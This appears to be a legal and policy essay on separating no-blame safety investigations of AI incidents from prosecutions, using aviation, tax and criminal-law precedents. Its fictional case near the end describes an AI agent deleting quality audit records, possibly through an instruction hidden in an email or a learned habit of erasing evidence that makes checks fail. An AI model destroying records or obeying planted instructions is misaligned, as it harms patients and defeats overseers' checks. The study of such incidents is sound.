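Witnesses in American air-accident investigations get much less secrecy. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident, but it does not mention criminal trials. The board's rules also limit the protected "report" to the document that contains its conclusions and the probable cause, so its staff's factual reports can be used as evidence. The board commonly puts interview transcripts in a public docket. The rule mainly keeps the board's opinions from being used to decide lawsuits, and does little to protect the people the board interviews.

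Those people have to rely on their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) concerned police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. State investigators told them they could refuse to answer but might lose their jobs for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. The Supreme Court held that the threat had coerced the officers, and that the state could not use their answers in a criminal trial.

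*Garrity* restrains the government, so it protects public employees but normally not an engineer whose private employer tells her to talk or be fired. It does apply when the government is really running the company's inquiry. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation of a Deutsche Bank trader to the bank and its lawyers, who interviewed him under threat of dismissal, and that his statements were therefore compelled in the *Garrity* sense. This finding did little for the trader because the judge also found that prosecutors had not used the statements improperly.

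An AI company might be in a similar position if a federal agency told it whom to interview and what to ask. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 seem to involve far less government direction, since they leave the investigation to the developer.

In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court decided how much protection a witness must receive before the government can force an answer. The witnesses wanted immunity from any prosecution over the matters they would discuss, but the Court held that the government may still prosecute if it doesn't use the testimony or anything derived from it. The government must then prove that all its evidence came from sources wholly independent of the testimony. The witness does not have to show how investigators used the testimony to find the evidence. The government's burden is heavy, and some prosecutions have failed because too many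 people had heard the protected testimony.

*Kastigar* immunity would help the engineer in a criminal case, but it would not stop a civil suit or keep her from being fired. It would not help her employer either, because companies have no right against self-incrimination. California's suit against OpenAI is civil and against a company, so even full immunity for every engineer would not have barred it.

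This protection does not cover false answers. In *United States v. Apfelbaum* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed immunised testimony to be used to prosecute the witness for lying in that testimony.

### The company's lawyer

At most companies, the first person to interview the engineer after a serious incident will be a lawyer or somebody working for one. She may assume that the conversation is private, as it would be if she had hired the lawyer, but the people she fears may learn what she said. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers during an internal investigation. That privilege belongs to the company, so careful lawyers begin with an "Upjohn warning", telling the employee that they represent the company and that the company alone may decide to disclose the interview.

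People the engineer has never met can make that decision long after the interview. A company may hand her account to prosecutors in the hope of a lighter penalty, or use it to dismiss her. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that control of the privilege passes to new management, or to a trustee if the company goes bankrupt. The engineer cannot object in any of these cases unless she had a lawyer–client relationship of her own.

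Two rulings on data breaches show what companies do to keep the privilege. After criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran two investigations, with one Verizon team looking into the breach for ordinary business reasons and another working for Target's lawyers. Customers' banks later sued and asked for the second team's work. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of it, but ordered it to hand over some emails in which its chief executive had merely updated the board.

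Capital One was less careful after its 2019 breach, which exposed data on about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work. Capital One first paid for this work from a budget for business costs, and it gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the court found that Mandiant would have written a very similar report without any litigation.

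In both cases, the courts were deciding whether plaintiffs could see the company's work, and no one asked what would be fair to the employees who had talked to the investigators. Target's privilege would not have stopped it from giving the interviews to the police.

The *Capital One* ruling also gives a company worried about lawsuits a reason to keep findings from the engineers who could use them, because sharing a report widely helps to show that it had a business purpose. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people in the industry for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often tell forensic firms to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all.

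OpenAI's review with CrowdStrike served both its lawyers and its safety work. A court could shield the review's findings from disclosure, as in *Target*, or order them disclosed, as in *Capital One*. The outcome would depend on how the review was contracted and budgeted and who received its findings, and OpenAI has not published those details. Whichever way a court ruled, the engineers who took part should not count on the privilege.

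### When the inquiry changes

For safety investigators to keep their promises, four things must happen when a trigger is met. The scheme proposed below combines parts of tax, aviation and criminal procedure, and no AI regime appears to include it.

1. **Interviews stop.** The safety team pauses every interview that touches the suspected conduct and records the time. It can resume, perhaps a day later, with witnesses whom the adversarial investigation does not concern.
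2. **The witness gets a warning.** It should say that the inquiry has changed, that later answers may count against the witness, that earlier ones remain protected, and that a company lawyer in the room represents the company. The witness should have time to find a lawyer of her own.
3. **New interviewers take over.** They start with no knowledge of what the witness said before.
4. **Earlier statements stay protected unless they were knowingly false.**

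The pause follows IRS practice in suspected fraud cases. The warning goes further, because IRS examiners do not explain why they have suspended an audit. American police must tell people about their rights to silence and a lawyer only before questioning them in custody, so an engineer interviewed at a conference table would normally get no warning. But she has already spent hours answering friendly questions under a promise. If the questions continue without any mention of the change, she will reasonably think the promise still holds, as Nicholas Tweel's accountant did when a tax examiner gave him a true but incomplete answer.

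Changing the interviewers matters even when the first ones are honest. They know what the engineer said about the chat and would find it hard not to ask about it, and she is used to trusting them.

The exception for false statements is the hardest of the four to write. Without it, a guilty manager could mislead the safety team at no risk. If it is too broad, a prosecutor could obtain any statement by alleging that something in it was untrue. One solution is to have a judge who is not involved in the case read the statement privately and release only the passages that the witness probably knew to be false. A mistake about a date, or a guess that turned out wrong, should stay protected.

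Witnesses should also have a short period after the warning to correct what they said. Similarly, under federal perjury law, a witness can sometimes avoid prosecution by admitting a lie during the same proceeding, before it has done much damage and before it is clear that the lie will be exposed. Some liars would exploit the correction period, but the safety team would at least learn the truth before it published a wrong explanation of the accident.

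A confession to the safety team should not by itself trigger an adversarial investigation. Suppose the engineer says that she deleted logs after receiving a preservation order. If her words alone triggered the investigation, all the evidence it produced against her would derive from them, and she could try to have it excluded. The trigger should instead be independent evidence, such as the server's record of the deletion. If there is none, the safety team should keep her confession and use it only for safety, even though this will occasionally let somebody go unpunished. But if people are still in danger, for instance because she has left an agent running, the team should pass on whatever is needed to stop the danger, and a court should keep that information out of any case against her.

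### Whether a promise that can end still buys candour

An engineer who hears all this at the start of an interview might decide to say nothing, because protection that can end between two questions sounds weak. How weak it is depends largely on whether what she has already said stays protected after that point.

Suppose speaking frankly is worth b to her, because she wants the fault repaired or simply dislikes hiding it. Let H be the harm if somebody uses her statement against her, q the chance that the inquiry turns adversarial, and r the chance that her statement then reaches her accusers, directly or through evidence it led to. She gains by speaking when b is greater than q × r × H, which means that she will speak as long as

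q < b / (r × H)

Suppose b is 1 and H is 20. If the change removes protection from earlier answers, r is 1 and she will speak only if the chance of a change is below 5%. If earlier answers stay protected and only one answer in ten leaks, r is 0.1 and she will speak if the chance is below 50%. Protecting earlier answers therefore makes her willing to accept ten times the risk of a change. The figures are invented, but this comparison does not depend much on them.

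The calculation also suggests who will still keep quiet. Under the second rule, an engineer who made an honest mistake may put the chance of the inquiry turning adversarial at 10% and talk freely, while somebody who deleted the logs to hide a crime may put it at 90% and say nothing. That silence is tolerable because a safety investigation was unlikely to get the truth from that person anyway. It would be worse to lose the account of an engineer who took a serious risk without meaning harm, and her estimate might be near 50%. If the two teams were poorly separated, with r = 0.5, she would keep quiet, because she would speak only if her estimate were below 10%.

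NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is some evidence that a limited promise can work. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The promise excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names still attached. People have still sent in tens of thousands of reports a year. But the reports mostly describe small errors, and the people who send them aren't being questioned about a disaster, so the system is weak evidence of how well such a promise would work in interviews after a serious AI incident.

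A limited promise of protection is therefore probably enough to get candour from most honest witnesses, provided that ending it never removes protection from statements already made. A promise with no exceptions would encourage somewhat more candour, but it would also protect people who lie to the safety team.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

The proposals for AI would mostly protect companies rather than witnesses. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which would spare a developer some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Piloting is sensible because there is little evidence on how much fear of legal consequences reduces disclosure. Victims would lose little from a trial limited to near misses, and officials could check whether reports arrived sooner and contained more information than before.

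The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies expect penalties or lawsuits. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, a restriction similar to Article 14's but set by private contract. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. Such a contract cannot stop a court from demanding the information.

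GovAI wants developers to report near misses to governments, whereas the Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better and warns that broad reporting duties may discourage sharing. The Forum's view deserves somewhat less weight because its members would have to do the reporting. But it mainly worries about exposure, and a mandatory report that nobody could use against the company would remove much of that worry.

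One objection to safe harbours is that they shield firms. A developer that knows it has been reckless could report within hours, attach its most damaging documents, and later argue that the safe harbour covers them all. This objection is strong against any safe harbour that forgives the incident itself, and against giving companies immunity from derivative use. Under that immunity, victims would have to prove an independent source for each document when the developer holds nearly all of them.

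The objection to a safe harbour has much less force if the safe harbour only makes the report inadmissible. Victims and regulators could still read the report and demand the underlying logs and emails, which would be ordinary evidence. Companies would gain less from reporting, so some would report less. Individuals need more protection because they can go to prison and they control few of the records. A reasonable rule would make the company's report inadmissible and give its engineers immunity from use and derivative use of their statements.

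The paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and summarised by IAPS proposes combining liability safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which approved auditors could help catch. For voluntary schemes, the paper suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. These measures address false reports better than reckless conduct, since a company can accurately report its own recklessness.

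A safe harbour also binds only the authorities that its legislature controls. California could promise not to use a developer's report, but Alabama could still subpoena it unless Congress overrode state law.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two groups behind the outside inquiry.

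OpenAI says that it "parted ways" with the three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face case.

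Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

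Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who had been one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion.

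The three deny leaking to the press and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The public evidence does not settle who is right, and the accounts may be partly compatible. Both sides could be sincere, with OpenAI objecting to the channel Korbak used and Korbak regarding the conversations as his job. A developer is entitled to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages are a poor way to talk to an outside investigator, particularly after 15 attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its communications. But nobody has published the dates or contents of the chats, so they may have had nothing to do with the inquiry.

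Even if the dismissals were justified, they may deter other witnesses. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct "considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. They are interested parties and don't say how many colleagues have been silenced. Still, an engineer deciding whether to help the next outside inquiry will know that the main contact for the last one lost his job about five weeks after its report came out.

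Some of what employees know is important. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. According to Constantin, their letter cites the New York Times and says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and why it justified firing them, and asked the company to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

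None of the four protections would have stopped these dismissals. Confidentiality limits what the safety body reveals, but an employer may already know who spoke. Admissibility rules bind courts, immunity binds prosecutors, and the privilege belongs to the employer. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger, but it covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people with responsibility inside the company, not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

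The risk of losing her job can be enough to keep the engineer quiet, even if no prosecutor could ever see her statement. If speaking is worth 1 to her and her job is worth 12, a 10% chance of losing the job is an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than she gains by speaking. An AI inquiry therefore needs a rule against retaliation, like the one that covers European aviation reports, and written instructions on what staff may tell outside investigators and through which channels.

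Such a rule could borrow the burden of proof from *Kastigar*. For a year after an interview, a company that wanted to dismiss a witness would have to show an outside reviewer that its reasons were independent of her co-operation. Dismissal would still be possible, since some witnesses may have leaked secrets. If OpenAI's evidence is as clear as the company says, it could have met that burden, and its remaining staff would have had more reason to believe the company.

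## Separating the two teams and sharing the evidence

The engineer's protection also depends on what the safety investigators do with her account. If one of them draws on it to tell a prosecutor to look at her manager's chats, the prosecutor is using her statement even if no document is shared. A firewall is the set of rules that keeps specified people and information in the safety investigation away from the adversarial one.

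As in the Shoreham case, physical and machine records, such as wreckage, server logs and old chat messages, should pass freely between the teams, while protected statements stay with the safety team. The safety team should also keep its notes, drafts, theories and recommendations to itself. Material such as cockpit recordings or the names of an AI company's users should pass only if a judge orders it.

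There is good reason to hold back the analysis, even though it contains no confession. It often rests on protected statements, and a reader can sometimes work out from a conclusion who supplied the facts. It also meets a lower standard of proof. Air Combat Command's official summary, *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations*, notes that US Air Force safety boards can deliberate on causes without a substantial burden of proof. A board may sensibly recommend checking every valve of one type because a single valve might have stuck, but that possibility is poor evidence against the mechanic who fitted the valve.

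Passing information from the adversarial team to the safety team does less harm than passing it the other way. Safety investigators cannot charge anyone, so giving them the results of a police search does the suspect no further harm. Withholding those results can be dangerous, for instance if the police find a fault that other aircraft share.

A safety report that repeats police evidence can still warn a suspect, and a prosecutor's theory may distract the safety team from other causes. The worst case is a prosecutor asking safety investigators to put a particular question to the engineer. They would then collect evidence for a prosecution in a friendly interview, much as the examiner did in Nicholas Tweel's tax audit. The firewall should therefore let facts through to the safety team but block requests about whom to interview and what to ask.

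### The US Air Force's two boards

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force appoints a safety board and then an accident board. The Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) assigns the accident board to gather evidence for lawsuits, claims and discipline. The accident board questions witnesses under oath and publishes its report. Its investigation is adversarial enough to need a firewall from the safety board, even though it is not criminal.

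The safety board goes first and has priority over the site, the evidence and the witnesses. Its report keeps the facts in one part and the protected statements and deliberations in another. The accident board can't start until the safety board has handed over the factual part and all other unprotected evidence and released its witnesses. The accident board then has 30 days, which a senior lawyer can extend.

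According to the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), safety investigators first ask a witness to talk without a promise of confidentiality, and offer one only if the witness is reluctant. If a witness lies, the whole statement loses its protection, not just the false passages.

Nobody who advised the safety board may sit on the accident board, and any accident board member who learns protected information about the accident must leave. The accident board's legal adviser reads everything from the safety board before the other members do and removes anything protected. The adviser also reviews the questions for witnesses. Before an interview, the accident board tells witnesses not to mention what the safety board asked them or what they answered. If a witness starts to do so, the board pauses the interview.

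If safety investigators find evidence that a crime caused the accident, they must stop immediately and notify the commander who convened the board. If the evidence is credible, the commander informs law enforcement and decides whether the safety work should continue. The criminal investigators receive all the unprotected material and the names of the witnesses, but not the protected statements.

The commander is also the weak point in this separation, because the same person normally convenes both boards, hears the safety board's briefing and later acts on the accident board's report. The rules forbid using protected information to discipline anyone or to decide whether to open a legal investigation. But a commander who has heard about a confession can't forget it, and it would be hard to show that it didn't influence a later decision. An AI regime could avoid this by having different officials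 receive the two teams' findings.

### The French arrangement

The European Union's air-accident regulation requires safety investigators and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how they will work together (Article 12(3)). France's air-accident bureau, the BEA, signed such an agreement with the justice ministry in September 2014. That agreement, the *Advance Arrangement Relating to Air Safety Investigations*, assumes that a safety investigation and a judicial one are running at the same time. The two teams normally examine the site side by side, and if one works without the other, it must give the other a full copy of what it recorded.

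Anything of interest to the judicial investigation goes under judicial seal and stays under seal even while the BEA holds it. Each transfer needs a written list of the items. Flight recorders always go to the BEA, but the judicial side can ask for a copy of the recordings, subject to the limits on sensitive information.

The arrangement's most useful rule for other fields covers tests that could damage evidence both teams need. If the BEA wants to run one, the magistrate has 14 days to reply and can:

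- accept, which silence also counts as;
- propose a joint test;
- ask for a delay, with reasons;
- object to the test or to the expert.

The BEA may go ahead even if someone objects or asks for a delay. If the magistrate wants to run such a test, the BEA has 14 days to claim the item for its own analysis first.

The French firewall is weaker on protected statements. Before using one, the judicial authority must consult the BEA's director and weigh the harm to safety work, so the same authority that wants the statement also judges the harm of using it.

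French law also requires public officials to report any crime they learn of at work and hand over the related material. The arrangement exempts what the BEA learns from safety reports that people file, unless the reports reveal gross misconduct, but it doesn't exempt interviews. Article 14 of the EU regulation should still protect interviews, so a BEA investigator who hears a confession in one faces conflicting rules about disclosing it.

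| | US Air Force | France |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The safety board holds the evidence, then transfers it in writing to the accident board | Whichever team has an item is responsible for it, under a judicial seal |
| Testing | The safety board has priority | 14 days' notice before a test that could damage shared evidence |
| Access to the site and records | The safety board first; the accident board then gets everything unprotected | Both teams at once; the BEA gets the flight recorders and the judicial side can get a copy |
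| Protected statements | They stay with the safety board | The judicial authority may use them after weighing the harm and consulting the BEA |
| People | Exposure to protected information disqualifies a member of the accident board | No rule disqualifies a judicial investigator who has seen it |

An AI inquiry could combine the Air Force's rules about people with the French rules about objects, whichever order the two teams work in.

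### The Nisour Square prosecution

On 16 September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater opened fire at Nisour Square in Baghdad, killing 14 Iraqi civilians and wounding 20. The guards worked for the US State Department, whose investigators interviewed all 19 members of the team within hours. Two days later the guards gave written statements on a standard form. The form contained a warning that they could lose their jobs if they refused to answer, and a promise of use and derivative-use immunity, meaning that no prosecutor would use their statements, or evidence gained from them, against them in a criminal case.

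The protection began to fail on the day the guards signed. State Department agents interviewed 14 Iraqi witnesses that same day, and one agent wrote that some of the questions may have drawn on what the guards had said. By 28 September ABC News had obtained the written statements and was quoting them. Two other members of the team, who later became important prosecution witnesses, read some of the statements in the press.

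In *United States v. Slough*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the charges against all five defendants at the end of 2009. The court found that the government had assigned experienced prosecutors to advise the trial team on handling protected statements, but the team repeatedly ignored their warnings. It sought out the statements and used them to decide whom to charge and to develop leads. To find out who had known what, the judge had held a three-week hearing with 25 witnesses, including the entire prosecution team.

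An appeals court revived the case against four of the men in April 2011, after prosecutors had dropped the charges against the fifth for the time being. In *United States v. Slough* (Williams, 2011), the court found that the trial judge had excluded too much evidence. A witness who has read a protected statement can still testify about things it did not contain, so the judge had to review the evidence line by line and separately for each defendant.

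The trial judge had also excluded any evidence that a protected statement had influenced at all. This included one guard's journal, because the guard wrote it partly in response to news reports that drew in part on the protected statements. Williams held that the journal was usable if the guard would probably have written it anyway. The press had also heard the same claims from other guards and from Blackwater representatives. Juries eventually convicted four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

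The appeal shows that a case can survive a leak, but the prosecution lost more than a year, and the court had to work out what each witness had read and when.

### A filter team and a dated record

The prosecutors who advised the trial team could warn it but could not stop it from getting the statements, so a filter team should control the material. Everything from the safety investigation would go to this team, which would remove protected statements and analysis and send the rest to the adversarial team with a dated list. It would record what it held back so a judge could review disputed items. Its members would never join the adversarial team. The Air Force's legal adviser does similar work, but stays on the accident board after reading material that the other members are not allowed to see.

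The filter team should also be small. Suppose each person who reads a protected statement has an independent chance s of letting it slip. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak is

r = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 2%, the risk of a leak is about 10% with five readers and about 50% with 34. In the earlier calculation, a rise of that size was enough to silence an engineer who had taken a serious risk without meaning harm. The 2% is invented, but for any similar figure the risk rises quickly with the number of readers.

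Each team needs its own AI system for searching documents. If both teams use the same assistant, and it keeps a shared index or memory, a protected statement could get through the firewall and turn up in the adversarial team's results without anyone having decided to share it.

The dated record should show what each team received, when and from whom. Williams notes that prosecutors can satisfy a court by proving that a witness never saw the protected statements, or that investigators recorded the witness's account before the witness saw them. If the adversarial team reads the manager's chats on Monday and the engineer mentions them to the safety team on Wednesday, the record proves that the adversarial team found the chats independently.

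If the adversarial team copied the chats on Monday but had not opened them by Wednesday, the date of copying proves much less. It would help if the team had already written down a plan to search the manager's messages. When an inquiry turns adversarial, the new team should therefore begin by listing the searches and interviews it plans, and give a dated copy to the filter team.

### Sorting the evidence from an AI incident

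*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the evidence investigators need about an AI agent: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The table sorts this and other evidence by how it might pass through a firewall. This sorting is a proposal that applies the aviation rules, and no AI law appears to contain it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it passes |
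|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts and the agent's written reasoning | What the agent received and did | Freely, with users' names masked |
| System documentation, including the developer's standing instructions | How the developer set the agent up | Freely, marked as confidential |
| Tool records | Whether a tool failed or delivered planted instructions | Freely |
| The model version involved | What the agent does when the facts change | Both teams query one frozen copy |
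| Training data and training records | Where the behaviour may have come from | Both teams inspect them on site; copies leave only by order |
| An account the company wrote for the safety team | How the company explains the incident | Only by order |
| Staff statements and the safety team's theories | What people knew, and what may have gone wrong | Not at all |

The agent's written reasoning belongs with the machine records because it existed before the inquiry and nobody had to promise the model anything to obtain it. If the safety team later runs tests on the model, the prompts and the model's answers should stay with that team. The prompts reveal the team's theories and could repeat a protected statement, for example by telling the model that a manager had ordered staff to ignore an alert. The adversarial team loses little because it can run its own tests.

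Investigators often need more than a copy of the model. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Investigators who tested the same model with different instructions might have found nothing wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that usually gives good, tailored advice but falls back on generic answers when it cannot reach customers' order histories. Only the tool records would show that the agent lacked this information.

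Training records matter most when no single decision explains a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. To check such an explanation, investigators would need the earlier version of the model and a record of each change.

### Models that disappear before anyone can test them

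Wreckage remains after an aircraft crash, but a developer can replace an online model overnight without changing the name its users see. There are often good reasons to do so, since an urgent repair may prevent another incident and old versions take up expensive hardware. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it deactivated the research model mainly responsible, so the outside investigators could not test that model.

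Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this. It requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The requirement probably covers urgent repairs too, because the same paragraph treats corrective action as part of the investigation.

But the provider does not have to get the authorities' permission or keep a copy of the old version. A provider could therefore report a planned change, make it and leave investigators without the old version to test. The paragraph also covers almost nothing yet, like the rest of Article 73.

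A preservation order could fill the gap by requiring a frozen copy on the first day. This could work as follows:

1. The developer copies the model's weights, its standing instructions, the surrounding software, the safety filters and the settings in use during the incident.
2. An independent custodian computes a cryptographic hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string.
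3. Both teams and the developer receive the hash. Anyone can later recompute it and check that the copy is unchanged.
4. The custodian runs the copy on isolated machines. Each team has its own account, and neither the other team nor the developer can see its questions.

The hash serves the same purpose as the French judicial seal, but it proves only that nobody has changed the copy since the custodian computed the hash. A dishonest developer could still hand over the wrong model. To check, investigators can give the copy the logged prompts from the incident and measure the probability that it would produce the logged answers. If the probability is very low, the copy is probably a different model or has different settings. This check works only if the logs come from a source the developer did not control, such as a customer's records.

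Unlike a piece of wreckage, a frozen model can be tested any number of times without being damaged, so the teams don't need to negotiate over who goes first. The French 14-day procedure would still be useful for servers, because a repair can permanently change them. But it is far too slow while an intruder is active, so in that case a quick copy made before the repair has to be enough.

Even a perfect copy can't recreate the whole incident, because websites change and other agents may have taken part. A model's answers also vary between runs, so the two teams may honestly reach different results.

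### Trade secrets

A developer may object to sharing evidence because its weights, training methods and safety filters are worth billions. The Department of the Air Force's rules on contractors suggest how to handle this objection. Under those rules, a contractor's proprietary information does not make a technical report privileged. Markings on the report keep the affected passages out of public releases, but the legal investigation still receives the report.

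Weights and training data need more care because a thief could do great harm with them. Investigators could examine them on secure machines and take away only notes and results. If those machines belong to the developer, the custodian should control the accounts and logs. Otherwise the developer could read the adversarial team's questions and work out what the team was looking for.

The developer's engineers may be the only people who understand a system well enough to explain it. They can help the safety team, but they should not advise the adversarial team on whether their own employer did wrong. The U.S. Air Force lets a contractor's staff advise the accident board only if their help is vital, no reasonable government alternative exists, and nothing suggests the contractor is at fault.

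### Users' privacy

Prompts can contain medical histories, business plans or confessions that have nothing to do with the incident. Giving both teams a developer's entire chat history would expose many innocent people and might lead investigators to open cases outside their remit. The filter team should first select conversations by a fixed rule, such as every session in which an agent contacted the victim's server. It can then replace each name with the same code wherever it appears, so investigators can still follow one user's actions.

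The safety team rarely needs to know who the user was. If the adversarial team suspects a particular user, it can ask a judge to order the filter team to reveal only that user's name. Masked logs can still reveal who users are, because people often identify themselves in what they write, so both teams should treat the logs as personal data.

### Too few experts for two teams

Keeping the teams separate takes twice as many specialists, and the AI safety field may not have enough. One organization, METR, is involved in the OpenAI, Anthropic and British inquiries. An adversarial team looking for independent experts could easily find that the best ones had already heard protected statements.

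Two U.S. Air Force instructions differ on whether an expert who helped the safety board may also advise the accident board. The 2019 instruction on accident boards allows this if there is no reasonable alternative and the board could not investigate thoroughly otherwise, but the expert may not reveal or rely on protected information. The 2021 instruction on safety boards forbids it without mentioning an exception. The stricter rule seems wiser when experts have heard confidential interviews, because nobody can check whether they are relying on what they heard.

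Experts who have examined only machines could reasonably serve both teams. The Department of the Air Force lets a technical expert write a shareable report from physical and factual evidence, and a separate report that draws on protected material and may not be shared. The shareable report may explain why a part broke but not what caused the accident. Similarly, an AI expert could report that a monitoring tool raised no alert because its log feed had stopped, and leave each team to decide what that meant for its inquiry.

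Safety authorities can also borrow staff from one another. Article 6 of the European Union's air-accident regulation lets one country's safety authority ask another's for help, free of charge as far as possible. A similar agreement between AI institutes would let a British team assist an American inquiry into a company the team had never worked with, although security rules might limit what foreign staff could see.

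The shortage of people who can explain why a model misbehaved may be less of a problem for the adversarial team. That team mainly needs to establish facts such as who read a warning or who deleted a log, and the lawyers and ordinary computer-forensics specialists who can do this are much easier to find. Most of the model experts can therefore join the safety team, as long as a few stay out of its interviews so that they can advise the adversarial team.

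## Staged, parallel and single inquiries compared

Triggers, protected statements and a firewall could each work alone but fail together, so it helps to test all three on one case. The following case is fictional, its figures are illustrative, and the staged protocol is a proposal.

A company that supplies hospitals with infusion tubing rents an AI agent to keep its quality records. An engineer at the AI developer maintains the agent's standing instructions. One Sunday night the agent deletes 4,000 audit records showing who tested each batch before it left the warehouse. On Monday a hospital asks about a batch that leaked, and the supplier cannot tell whether anyone tested it.

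The engineer may have instructed the agent to delete the records. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in an email that the agent read that evening. Or the model may have learned in training to remove whatever makes a check fail. This last possibility is plausible, since METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists erasing evidence among its examples of deceptive behaviour by agents. The causes can also combine. For example, a careless instruction might trigger a learned habit.

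### The staged inquiry

The protocol assumes an independent board with a duty officer, which AI does not have at present.

| Stage | Trigger | Decider | What may be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation, day 0 | A serious incident, with no suspicion needed | The board's duty officer | Warnings to hospitals |
| No-blame interviews and tests, days 1–7 | The records are secure | The head of the safety team | Safety warnings; statements stay with the team |
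| First sign of concealment, day 8 | An independent copy shows that a record changed after the preservation order | The head of the safety team, who must report it | The conflicting records, but no interviews |
| Decision, day 10 | Deliberate wrongdoing is likely enough to pass the threshold | Three board members who have read no interviews | Written reasons, once the evidence is safe |
| Split into two teams | The board members' decision | The board runs the safety team and a prosecutor runs the other | Machine records, but no protected statements |
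| Closure or return | The case ends, or a 60-day review finds the suspicion too weak | The prosecutor on charges; the board members on a return | Physical and digital evidence goes to the team still at work |

The duty officer issues the preservation order at noon on Monday. It covers the developer, the supplier, the email host and the cloud provider that stores the agent's settings. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies that deploy AI systems cannot always monitor the context that users give them, so the supplier alone may not know what the agent had read. The officer also withdraws the agent's permission to delete files, and the supplier warns hospitals about every batch with a missing record. At six that evening a custodian takes a frozen copy of the model and its instructions.

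On Wednesday the engineer gives the safety team a protected statement. She says that on Friday her manager had her add a line telling the agent to remove entries that failed a nightly check, and that six other customers' agents have the same line. That line isn't in the frozen copy. Because patients may be at risk, the team immediately asks the six customers to withdraw their agents' permission to delete, but it doesn't tell any prosecutor what she said.

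Meanwhile, the team's technical staff rerun Sunday's job, because a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who investigate alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. With the frozen instructions, the agent deletes the records in three of 50 reruns without the suspicious email and in four of 50 with it, so the email made little or no difference. The agent does seem to have the learned habit, but the habit would rarely cause the deletion by itself.

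The cloud provider's backup from Saturday arrives on day 8 and contains the missing line. The provider's log shows that a shared maintenance account removed the line at 3 p.m. on Monday, three hours after the preservation order. The removal meets the conduct trigger for altered records. The trigger does not depend on the engineer's statement, because the team asked for the backup on Monday, before she spoke on Wednesday.

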